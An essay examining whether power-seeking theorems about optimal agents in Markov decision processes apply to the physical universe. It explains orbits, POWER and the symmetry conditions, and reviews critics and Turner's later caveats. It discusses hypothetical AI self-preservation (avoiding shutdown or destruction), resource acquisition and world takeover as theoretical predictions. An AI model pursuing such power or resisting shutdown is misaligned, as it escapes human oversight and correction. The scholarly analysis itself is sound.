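# Whether the physical universe has the symmetry that power-seeking theorems assume

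## The question and the decision model behind it

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about ideal decision-makers in small abstract models of the world. They show that, in models with a certain kind of symmetry, most of the goals an agent could have favour whichever action keeps more options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) proved the best-known of these results. Its running example has eight states. People want to conclude that, in the physical universe, an agent with almost any goal would gather matter and energy on a very large scale if given the chance. Drawing that conclusion from these proofs requires assuming that the universe has the symmetry too. Whether it does is partly a question of physics, and hardly anyone has written on it.

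The theorems build on an older idea called instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that, roughly, some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, such as a very long list of the digits of pi. Staying in existence and having more energy would both help the agent produce that list.

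Bostrom reasoned that once an agent can build a self-copying spacecraft, one successful launch is enough to start colonising a large part of the observable universe, so even a marginal use for the extra matter would justify the launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to make better plans and build stronger defences. The colonised region would grow until the accelerating expansion of space made it physically impossible to acquire more. But he noted that an agent that would need many resources for spaceflight may do better to stay at home, and that a latecomer may find that rivals already hold everything.

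*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal realisation is the claim that certain means would help with many goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many agents would pursue those means, which needs a separate argument. The symmetry condition bears on goal realisation. If the physical world lacks the symmetry, the theorems do not even show that more resources serve most goals, and that claim would need a different argument.

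Published examples of the step from proof to forecast are easy to find. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) mentions the conditions under which he proved instrumental convergence, and in the next sentence predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In the paper that presented the proof, Turner and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In May 2023, Turner added a note to his informal introduction to the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in AI training. That objection concerns how real systems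 acquire their goals, so it would apply whether or not the universe has the symmetry the theorems assume.

The literature on the symmetry itself is brief. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner lists among the limits of his results that not all environments have the right symmetries, though he adds that most of the environments "we think about" seem to have them. His examples across these works include Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, and a room with a vase in it. Games have regular layouts because someone designed them that way. It is not obvious that a burning star or an expanding space has a comparable regularity.

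### States, policies and discounting

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given current state and action. In Pac-Man, the state is the whole game screen and the actions are the directions in which the player can move. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so if two games reach the same screen by different routes, the same move has the same chance of leading to each next screen. Turner and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can see which one it is in.

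A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state and represents a goal. Pac-Man's usual scoring rule is one reward function. Another gives 1 whenever Pac-Man is in the top left corner and 0 otherwise. The theorems hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and let the reward function vary, so that one can ask how the best behaviour changes with the goal.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state ("at this screen, go left"), and a policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward. Real agents are seldom optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to many other decision procedures in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), provided that changing a parameter can redirect the procedure to a different outcome.

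To compare policies one needs a convention about time. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a factor from 0 to 1 by which reward one step later counts for less, so that a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ is worth

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots$$

At a discount rate of $\gamma = 1/2$, reward on the next turn counts half as much as reward now, and reward in two turns counts a quarter as much. The name is a little misleading, since a patient agent has a high discount rate.

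At $\gamma = 1$ the sum usually grows without limit, so the theory switches to average reward, where only the long-run share of time spent in each state matters. These shares are called a recurrent state distribution. For example, a Pac-Man player who alternates forever between two squares has a recurrent state distribution of one half on each. Under average reward, an agent that earns nothing for a million years and then 5 per step forever does better than one that earns 4 per step from the first day.

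A terminal state is a state that every action leaves unchanged, such as the "game over" screen. Once there, the agent keeps collecting that screen's reward at every step, so if the reward function gives "game over" a high reward and everything else a low one, the best plan is to walk into a ghost.

### Candy now, or wait

Turner's standard small case has five states. From *start*, the agent can take the candy or wait. If it waits, it chooses between a chocolate bar and a hug from a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are all terminal states.

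What the theorems count as the agent's options are visit distributions. A visit distribution is the discounted total of time that a policy spends in each state:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state it begins from, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ a list with a 1 for the state occupied at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average in case the transitions involve chance, which they do not in this game. From *start* there are three visit distributions, and at $\gamma = 1/2$ they come to:

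| Plan | start | wait | candy | chocolate | hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take candy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wait, then chocolate | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| wait, then hug | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The candy entry in the first row is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1. Every row totals 2, or in general $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the total discounted time is the same for every policy and only its division among the states differs.

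The value of a plan is then the sum over states of its visit distribution times the reward. Suppose the reward is 0.6 for candy, 0.9 for chocolate, 0.2 for the hug, and 0 for the other two states. At $\gamma = 1/2$, candy is worth 0.6 and chocolate 0.45, so the agent takes the candy. The two plans are equally valuable at $\gamma = 2/3$, and above that the agent waits for the chocolate. The choice changes only because the future counts for more, while the goal and the world stay the same.

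With average reward the time spent at *start* and *wait* drops out altogether, and the agent heads for whichever of the three terminal states pays best. Now take three distinct rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, and deal them out to the three terminal states in every possible way:

| candy | chocolate | hug | optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | take candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | take candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
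| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

Waiting is optimal in four of the six cases. Turner's *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* explains this by swapping rewards. If candy is strictly best, swapping its reward with chocolate's or the hug's gives that other item the highest reward and makes waiting optimal. Each assignment that favours candy therefore yields two that favour waiting.

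The orbit of a reward function $R$ is the set of all reward functions made by permuting which state gets which reward. Strictly speaking, an orbit shuffles the rewards of *all* the states, including *start* and *wait*. Five distinct rewards give 120 permutations, of which 80 favour waiting, so the share is still two thirds. If some rewards are equal, ties appear. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit with five members. One favours candy, two favour waiting, and the two that reward *start* or *wait* favour neither, since an agent that maximises average reward gets nothing from either state in the long run.

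The two-thirds figure depends on how patient the agent is. Near $\gamma = 0$, the agent looks one step ahead and compares the reward of candy with the reward of *wait*, and a permutation is equally likely to give either state the larger reward. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner gives the two ends of the range, one half and two thirds, for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. His post does not give the values in between, but a little algebra shows that the chance that waiting is optimal is $1/2 + \gamma/6$.

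### POWER

Everyday talk of power means something like the ability to get what one wants, whatever that turns out to be. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number. They take a state, find the best value that an agent could achieve from it for each of many reward functions, and average. Two adjustments follow. The agent has no control over the fact that it begins in state $s$, so they subtract the reward of $s$ itself. And since total discounted time grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, they rescale the result so that it stays finite:

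$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of an optimal policy for $R$ from state $s$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of reward functions to average over. POWER is capitalized to distinguish the formal quantity from the ordinary word.

In the candy game, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent at *candy* has no choice left and can expect ½ per step, the average of one random draw. At *wait* it can pick the better of two draws, which averages ⅔. The POWER of *start* rises from ⅔ for a very impatient agent to ¾, the average of the best of three draws, for a very patient one. POWER-seeking is defined only as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so waiting seeks more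 POWER than taking the candy, by ⅔ to ½.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues built a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER of ¾ and the other to a state with POWER of ⅔, yet the second action is optimal with probability ⅔. The first state keeps open every long-run option worth having from the second, plus one more, but for most reward functions going through it is a detour. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney proved that neither power nor any other convergent goal gives a complete ordering of the options an agent might face. He argues that convergence is a better guide to behaviour when an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

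The figures also depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only candy, then *candy* has the highest POWER in the game and *wait* has none. A critic could fairly object that the choice of distribution determines the result. Turner and colleagues use orbits to answer this objection. They take any distribution, permute it in every possible way, compare POWER under each permuted version, and count the results, so they don't have to defend one distribution as the natural one.

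### What "most" counts

In the theorems, "most reward functions favour action $a$ over action $b$" has an exact meaning. For *every* reward function $R$,

$$\left|\{R' \text{ in the orbit of } R : a \text{ beats } b\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{R' \text{ in the orbit of } R : b \text{ beats } a\}\right|$$

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of each orbit, in which $a$ must never lose. The requirement is strict in that it must hold in every orbit, but it is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because a tie satisfies it. If an agent could choose only between candy and chocolate, most reward functions would, in this sense, favour candy over chocolate, and most would also favour chocolate over candy. To rule this out, the theorems include a second clause giving the conditions under which the reverse inequality fails. Even if most permutations rank state $x$ below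 $y$ and most rank $y$ below $z$, it doesn't follow that most rank all three in that order, because the two majorities may consist of different permutations.

The theorems count permutations of a reward function, giving each equal weight, whether or not any agent has the resulting reward function. If a factory built a thousand robots that all wanted candy, all thousand would take the candy, but waiting would still be optimal for two thirds of the permutations. Turner and colleagues grant in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice. When asked about this in the comments on *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner replied that he was making no claim about which variants people will actually specify, so anyone who wants to forecast behaviour has to add such a claim.

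The same post shows that if one set of options contains $n$ separate copies of another, the larger set is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit. This result makes the theory look strong at large scales. In the candy game, $n$ is 2. Turner suggests that in the real world an agent can do trillions of things if it stays alive and not many if it doesn't, so nearly every permutation would make survival optimal.

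The result of that step depends on how the modeller lists the states. A commenter on the post raised this problem using the candy game. Suppose the candy comes in two flavours that the agent can choose between, and the modeller records them as separate terminal states. There are then two endings on each side, and waiting is better in only half of the permutations. If the modeller also splits chocolate and hug in two, there are four endings against two, and the share returns to two thirds. So the answer is stable only when extra detail is added evenly to both branches. Turner agreed and said he had only the start of a theory of which descriptions give the same answer.

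Physics has to supply the list of states for the physical universe, whereas a game's designer decides what the game's states are. Physics also determines whether the options available after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options available after another. The test cases are the destruction of an agent, a world described atom by atom, a fuel supply that burns only once, the choice to wait for a colder universe before computing, galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach, and the final state of the universe itself.

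## What the theorems require of an environment

Turner and colleagues proved two main results about which action most reward functions favour. One holds at every discount rate, but few environments meet its conditions. The other's conditions are easier to meet, but it holds only for agents that maximise average reward. Both results depend on a relabelled copy. The paper's running example shows what that is and why having one is enough.

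### Swapping left for right

With plainer names than the paper's symbols, the eight states of the example allow these moves:

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| start | go to L0, to R0, or to the dead end |
| L0 | go to L1 or L2 |
| L1 | stay, or go to L2 |
| L2 | go to L1 |
| R0 | go to R1 or R2 |
| R1 | stay, or go to R2 |
| R2 | stay, or go to R1 |
| dead end | stay |

The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. Going left gives four visit distributions, because the agent can enter at L1 or L2 and then either settle in L1 or alternate between the two. Going right gives six, because the agent can also settle in R2.

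If we swap L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, and leave the start and the dead end alone, each of the four left-hand plans becomes a right-hand plan that visits the matching states at the same times. In this sense, the right side contains a copy of the left. The two right-hand plans that settle in R2 are left over.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 to L2 and 0 to everything else, and $\gamma = 1/2$. The best plan is to go left and visit L2 every other step, which earns ¼ + 1/16 + … = ⅓. Going right earns nothing. The swap moves the reward to R2, so the best plan is now to go right and stay there, which earns ½.

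The same thing happens to every reward function that favours left. Write $\phi R$ for the reward function $R$ after the swap, and $V_{\text{left}}$ and $V_{\text{right}}$ for the value of the best plan on each side. If $R$ favours left, then

$$V_{\text{left}}(\phi R) \;\le\; V_{\text{right}}(R) \;<\; V_{\text{left}}(R) \;\le\; V_{\text{right}}(\phi R)$$

The middle inequality is the assumption that $R$ favours left. The first holds because a left-hand plan earns under $\phi R$ what its right-hand copy earns under $R$, which is at most what the best right-hand plan earns under $R$. The last holds because the best left-hand plan under $R$ has a right-hand copy that earns the same under $\phi R$. The swap doesn't change the dead end's reward, so if left beats the dead end before the swap, right beats it afterwards.

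Doing the swap twice restores the original reward function, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. In any orbit, each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as favour left. In some orbits more favour right, because for some reward functions the best plan is to go straight to R2 and stay there.

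### The result for any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 of the paper states this in general. Take a state $s$ with two actions, $a$ and $a'$. Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions that begin at $s$ and come from policies that take $a$ there, and define $F_{a'}$ likewise. The main precondition is that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. The relabelling has to consist of swaps between pairs of states, and it has to work at every discount rate at once. Two conclusions follow, each with a further precondition:

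- For most distributions over reward functions, $a$ leads on average to states with at least as much POWER as $a'$ does, provided that the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$.
- For most distributions, $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$, provided that no third action at $s$ leads to any of the states that the agent can reach through $a$ or $a'$.

Both conclusions hold for all $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. If $F_a$ also includes a plan that lies outside the copy and is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse claims fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

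The extra preconditions rule out two problems. First, $F_{a'}$ includes only policies that take $a'$ whenever the agent is at $s$. If the agent could take $a'$, return to $s$, and then take a different action, it would have more power after $a'$ than $F_{a'}$ indicates. Second, the swap changes rewards on both sides of the comparison, so a third action whose route ran through the same states would also change in value, and might become more valuable than both.

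### Why a copy has to match in time

A visit distribution records when the agent is in each state as well as which states it visits, so counting the endings on each side is not enough. In the candy game, an agent that takes the candy spends a discounted total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps with it. An agent that waits reaches the chocolate one step later, so it spends only $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps with it. These numbers differ for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so no relabelling turns the candy plan into a waiting plan. Proposition 6.9 therefore does not apply, even though waiting leads to two endings and taking the candy leads to one.

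This matters because the conclusion can fail, as the following count shows. The count does not come from the paper, but it is short enough to check by hand. Suppose $\gamma = 1/2$ and the rewards 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 are assigned to the five states in every possible way. The agent takes the candy whenever its reward is higher than the average of the reward of *wait* and the reward of the better treat behind it. If candy has 12, *wait* has 8 and chocolate has 15, the average is 11.5 and the agent takes the candy. Of the 120 permutations, 70 favour the candy and 50 favour waiting, so most of this orbit favours the option with fewer endings.

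Under average reward, 80 of the same 120 permutations favour waiting. So a one-step delay is enough to reverse the majority when the agent discounts steeply and the reward function's values cluster near their maximum.

Giving the candy a matching delay fixes this. If the agent has to walk to a shop before it gets the candy, we can swap *shop* with *wait* and candy with chocolate, and Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate. In a physical case, the two branches must have matching travel times, or at least the larger branch must include options that arrive exactly when the smaller one's do. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that the proposition relies on "hard-to-satisfy".

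### The result for agents that never discount

Theorem 6.13 avoids most of this difficulty by ignoring everything that happens before the agent settles down. It compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, $D$ and $D'$, both reachable from the same state. There are two preconditions:

1. $D$ contains a copy of $D'$.
2. The options in $D$ and $D'$ share no state with any other recurrent distribution that would be strictly best for some reward function.

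Then, for most distributions over reward functions, ending up in $D$ is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in $D'$. The reverse claim fails if $D$ includes something beyond the copy that is strictly best for some reward function. The theorem applies to the candy game, where $D'$ contains only candy and $D$ contains chocolate and hug, and the extra step of waiting no longer matters.

Timing still matters somewhat even here, because the long-run shares of time spent in each state have to match. An agent that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, and relabelling the states cannot turn that into spending all its time in one.

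Corollary 6.14 is the simplest version to use. If an agent can reach either of two states and stay there for good, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the first state is at least as good as ending up in it. With a third such state, the majority is strict in some orbits. Because the corollary covers terminal states, it can be used to derive shutdown avoidance, the case that matters most for the destruction of an agent. But it also covers any other state the agent can hold. For most reward functions, a robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will not end up standing on one particular floor tile, though it may walk across it.

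We can't infer from either result which action the agent will take on the way. An online discussion of the paper includes an example in which a car on a one-way street with four parking places can either park or drive on. If the four places have different rewards, the best one lies ahead of a car at the first place in three quarters of the permutations, so driving on is usually optimal. But driving on lowers the car's POWER, from ⅘ to ¾ for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the car can't come back. Turner replied that the theorem still correctly implies that the car tends not to end up at the last place, but the same is true of the first place.

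The theorems yield predictions about actions only where the environment has what Turner and colleagues describe as a fork in the road. The two actions must lead to sets of long-run options that share no state, and one set must contain a copy of the other. The one-way street has no such fork, because a car that stays at the first place can still reach every place ahead.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" only partly extends its results from $\gamma = 1$ to discount rates just below it. The paper proves that POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that strictly gains POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also gains it when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. It has no such result for the probability that an action is optimal, and leaves that to future work. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the environment. In a universe where some options take billions of years to reach, a discount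 rate that looks very close to 1 may not be close enough.

### What the authors concede

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. It also notes that "irregular stochasticity" in an environment can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet, and it leaves "almost similar" option sets to future work. Turner has said elsewhere that a randomly generated environment is unlikely to satisfy the conditions.

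One argument for expecting the required symmetry is that the environments in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, are usually not random. They tend to be spatially regular and to split into independent factors. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its position consists of a room number and a place within the room, so its long-run options fall into three matching sets. This argument is reasonable for simulated rooms, which a programmer typically builds by repeating the same code. Whether two regions of the physical world ever match so exactly depends on how finely one describes them.

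The restriction to finite state spaces matters more for cosmology than for games. Suppose an agent could reach infinitely many terminal states by going left and infinitely many by going right, and number the states on each side 1, 2, 3 and so on. Swapping left state $n$ with right state $2n$ puts a copy of the whole left side inside the right and leaves the odd-numbered right states unused. The reverse swap puts a copy of the right side inside the left, so each side is "larger" than the other. Counting the members of an orbit fails in the same way, since the members that favor left and those that favor right can both be infinite in number. Comparing them would require another measure of size, which the theorems do not provide.

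### A critic's list

One reader, who reports spending more than 40 hours on successive versions of the paper, complained on a forum that it never gives a simple description of the environments it covers. Turner agreed that it should state the general principle more clearly. The reader later listed four kinds of case where, in their interpretation, the theorems do not or may not apply: environments with chance, environments with cycles other than a terminal state's loop to itself, states where the agent can take a reversible action, and states where only the action that does not seek power leads to a cycle of some given length. The list needs a careful check because the physical world has all of these features.

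The theorems' definitions allow random transitions, so the critic's claim that the theorems are generally not applicable to stochastic environments is too strong as a matter of logic. Suppose the left action tosses one fair coin, while the right action offers a choice among three fair coins with different outcomes. The right side then contains a copy of the left. But the probabilities must match exactly, so no copy exists if the coins on the right land heads 51% of the time.

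The critic's best example is a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. Running into a ghost always leads to one particular "game over" screen, but staying alive doesn't guarantee any particular ending, because the player can't control where the ghost will be. So no option that involves staying alive is a copy of immediate death, and Corollary 6.14 gives no result.

Without the proof, the conclusion can fail too, as a smaller example from neither side of that exchange shows. An agent can switch itself off, which puts it permanently in the state *off*, or press a button that tosses a fair coin and puts it permanently in *heads* or *tails*. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to one of these states and 0 to the other two. Pressing the button is better if the 1 is on *heads* or *tails*, and switching off is better if it is on *off*, so pressing is better for two of the three possible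 reward functions. If the reward function instead gives −1 to one state and 0 to the others, switching off is better for two of the three, because it is the only sure way to avoid a −1 on *heads* or *tails*. Neither action is therefore better for most reward functions in every orbit. If the button led at random to one of a hundred states instead of two, switching off would be better for a hundred of the 101 reward functions that give −1 to one state.

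In the theorems, an agent's options are the endings it can reliably steer to. An agent that faces several possible endings therefore has more options than an agent with one ending only if it controls which ending occurs.

The theorems can apply to environments with cycles, although cycles add to what has to match. The running example has a cycle between L1 and L2 and another between R1 and R2, and the theory of recurrent state distributions exists to deal with cycles. The critic says only that the theorems "may not" apply when there are cycles, which is correct.

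The critic is partly right about reversible actions. The first conclusion of Proposition 6.9 does not cover cases where the agent can return after taking the smaller action, but it does allow the agent to return after taking the larger one. Suppose the agent starts with only two choices: one action destroys it, and the other leads to a state where it can stay or turn back. The plan to stay is a copy of the plan that ends in destruction, so the proposition applies.

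But the freedom to go back spoils one of the paper's own illustrations. Turner and colleagues write that Proposition 6.9 "suggests" a robot would usually avoid breaking a vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. Imagine a corridor of two squares, where the robot can break the vase or spare it as it steps from the first square to the second. After breaking the vase, it can step back and stand on the first square for good. The matching plan on the other side would have it stand on the first square for good with the vase whole. That is the very state the robot started in, and every policy in the comparison has to step off that square, because stepping off is the action under study. So there is no exact copy. (Turner has elsewhere cited a more general lemma from the paper's appendix in support of the vase claim.)

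Reversible moves are less of a problem for the theorems at $\gamma = 1$. Pac-Man can often turn round, but Corollary 6.14 still applies to the ordinary game because it compares where the player ends up. The paper also proves that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient agent has little to gain or lose from a step it can reverse, so it would be surprising if the theorems implied much about such steps.

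If the smaller side includes a loop of three states and the larger side has no such loop, the critic is right that the larger side contains no copy of the whole smaller side, but the conclusion may still hold. Suppose the agent can go left and alternate forever between states $x$ and $y$, or go right and stay forever in either $p$ or $q$. Spending half the time in each of two states is not a copy of spending all the time in one. But if $x$ is swapped with $p$ and $y$ with $q$, the original proof still works, because the average of two rewards is never more than the larger of them. If only $p$ were available on the right, the argument would fail, and the arithmetic would be the same as for the coin and the off switch.

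The preconditions are sufficient for the result but not necessary. If a physical case doesn't meet them, agents might still seek power there, but these proofs give no reason to expect it.

### Agents that are not optimal, and options that come in many copies

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probabilities of choosing from a set of outcomes $A$ or a set $B$. In the simplest case, Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$. This is the swap argument without the assumption of an optimal policy. An agent that makes the same choice whatever its parameter isn't retargetable.

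"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" proves that many decision-making procedures are retargetable, meaning that changing their goals can change which outcomes they choose. These include agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best, agents that accept anything above a threshold, and even agents that minimise reward. For most reward functions, a reward-minimising Pac-Man agent would still avoid the nearest ghost at first, because the worst outcome is more likely to be among the many it can reach only by surviving.

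Whether an agent can be retargeted also depends on its competence. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward function can redirect it to treasure elsewhere, and it has no tendency to leave. A better explorer, such as the later algorithm Go-Explore, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

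The $n/(n+1)$ bound also holds for these procedures, under the conditions stated in the theorem. $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ relabellings, each of which carries $A$ to a part of $B$ and leaves the other copies in place. Each parameter that favours $A$ then gives $n$ different parameters that favour $B$, so at most one in $n+1$ can favour $A$. With 500 copies, $B$ does at least as well as $A$ in more than 99.8% of every orbit.

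"At least as well" includes ties, and there can be many. One of the paper's tables shows an agent choosing among a ghost, an apple and a cherry, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. It picks at random among the outcomes worth 3 or more. The fruit side contains two copies of the ghost side, so the bound is two thirds of the permutations. The agent is more likely to choose fruit than the ghost in only two of the six permutations, those in which the ghost is worth 0. In the other four, it is equally likely to choose the ghost or fruit.

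None of this relaxes the demands on the environment very much. For agents that choose by the value of outcomes, Turner and Tadepalli still assume that one set of outcomes contains copies of the other, and they also require each relabelling to map the full set of available outcomes onto itself. The permuted parameters must also be among those under consideration, and they may not be when goals depend only on a few features of the world, such as how many galaxies the agent holds. Their most general theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they write that they do not see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent observes only in part, and the real universe may well be such an environment. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model, though an earlier result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does not, so the same demands probably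 recur across much of the literature.

### What Turner has taken back

Turner has since written notes distancing himself from parts of this work. He does not withdraw any proof in them, though readers sometimes take them as a retraction of the theorems. His note of May 2023 is based on the view that reward in training only adjusts an agent's internal workings, so treating reward functions as the agent's goals is a mistake. Turner and Tadepalli include a footnote to that effect. He has written that the 2021 paper makes this mistake strongly and the 2022 paper less so, and that he still finds the theory beautiful. In 2024 he also withdrew his endorsement of an informal post about the 2021 results, describing its technical explanations as correct and its speculation as wrong.

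### Two meanings of "symmetry"

Turner calls the relabelling an environmental symmetry, because the permutations of a set of states form the symmetric group. He at first regarded such symmetries as convenient conditions for a proof, but later came to suspect that they are the main reason for instrumental convergence. Physics also has many symmetries, but this doesn't show that the physical universe has the ones the theorems need.

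The argument confuses the symmetry of physical laws with the symmetry the theorems require. A symmetry of physical law is a transformation, such as rotation or translation, that leaves the laws unchanged. For example, experiments come out the same if the whole laboratory is rotated. If a space probe sits exactly halfway between two identical stars, with nothing else around, rotating the scene by 180 degrees exchanges the stars and leaves everything else as it was. The probe could do the same things at either star, at the same times and with the same probabilities. Each set of options is then a copy of the other, so the theorems imply a tie between them.

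Unlike such a rotation, the relabelling in the theorems doesn't have to preserve the agent's possible moves. In the eight-state example, it carries R2, where the agent can stay, to L2, where it can't, so it isn't a symmetry of the whole environment. It only has to carry the smaller set of options into the larger one. Mathematicians would call this an embedding, and it is useful because the larger set can't be embedded in the smaller one.

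Symmetries of physical law can still help supply the parts the theorems need. If a third identical star is placed behind one of the original two, where the probe can reach it only from that side, the scene loses its rotational symmetry. The options at the lone star still have a copy on the other side, which now has additional options too. The third star must not disturb its neighbour, or the match is inexact. The copy exists because the laws are the same in both places, and the other side has more options because the layout is asymmetric. Both conditions are needed, but only the first is a fact about physical law. If the lone star is a little closer than its counterpart, the arrival times no longer match, and the argument for an agent that discounts then needs another option on the larger side with the right arrival time.

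### Four questions to ask of a physical case

The preconditions reduce to a test that can be put to any physical choice between two actions.

1. **What counts as a state?** The answer determines what the permutations permute. It has to be detailed enough that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A description that groups many physical arrangements together may create copies that a finer one destroys, or the other way round. Fully detailed histories cause trouble of their own, because a world that never returns to an earlier state branches like a tree.

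2. **Is the state space finite?** If it isn't, the theorems do not apply as they stand, and each side may contain a copy of the other.

3. **Does one set of options contain a copy of the other?** Every plan on the smaller side needs a counterpart on the larger side with the same probabilities and, for an agent that discounts, the same timing. The agent has to be able to bring the outcome about, since a mere chance of it is not a copy. One also has to check the side conditions on returning to the starting state and on third actions.

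4. **Which discount rate does the agent have?** Below $\gamma = 1$ only Proposition 6.9 says which action most reward functions make optimal, and it needs a match at every step. At $\gamma = 1$ delays drop out and Theorem 6.13 applies, but then only what the agent can do forever counts, and physics may not allow it to do much forever.

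## An agent is destroyed and the universe goes on

The theorems are most convincing when one of the available actions would destroy the agent. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man player next to a ghost. If the player moves left, it dies and the game stays forever on a "game over" screen showing the final configuration. The player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by moving in other directions.

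The game-over screen is one of at least three states that the player can reach and then stay in forever. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that, for most reward functions, a player who maximises average reward ends up somewhere else. Such a player could still pass through an ordinary state on the way, but nobody can leave the game-over screen, so a player who ends up elsewhere must never enter it. Moving left into the ghost leads only to that screen, so most reward functions favour some other move. If there were exactly 1,000 other endings that the player could choose and stay in, all with different rewards, moving left would be optimal in one of every 1,001 permutations.

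This is narrower than the claim that most goals favour survival. Dying elsewhere in the maze leaves a different final configuration, and therefore a different terminal state. Many of the thousands of terminal states are presumably later deaths, and some players avoid the ghost in order to reach one of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* says that the player avoids *immediate* death in order to reach a future terminal state.

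### One history for the dead

Outside a game, the world keeps changing after an agent is destroyed. Suppose a space probe can crash into a planet or fly past it. After a crash, the fragments cool, the planet keeps turning and the stars keep burning, so the world passes through an enormous number of further states. None of these need be terminal, so Corollary 6.14 does not apply as it stands. The number of states after a crash might even suggest that destruction leads to the larger set of options.

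Events after an agent is destroyed don't add to its options as the power-seeking theorems count them. The theorems count visit distributions, and each visit distribution belongs to a policy. A destroyed spacecraft's policy may still specify "fire the left thruster", but the fragments will drift the same way whatever the policy specifies. Turner and colleagues point out that all policies give the same visit distribution at a terminal state. The same holds in any state after which the agent's actions have no effect, however eventful the future is.

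POWER gives the same verdict. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, every later state is worth ½ on average, and the discounted time still to come totals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. So

$$\text{POWER}(\text{destroyed}) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

That is also the POWER of an agent that has taken the candy in the five-state game, where nothing ever happens again.

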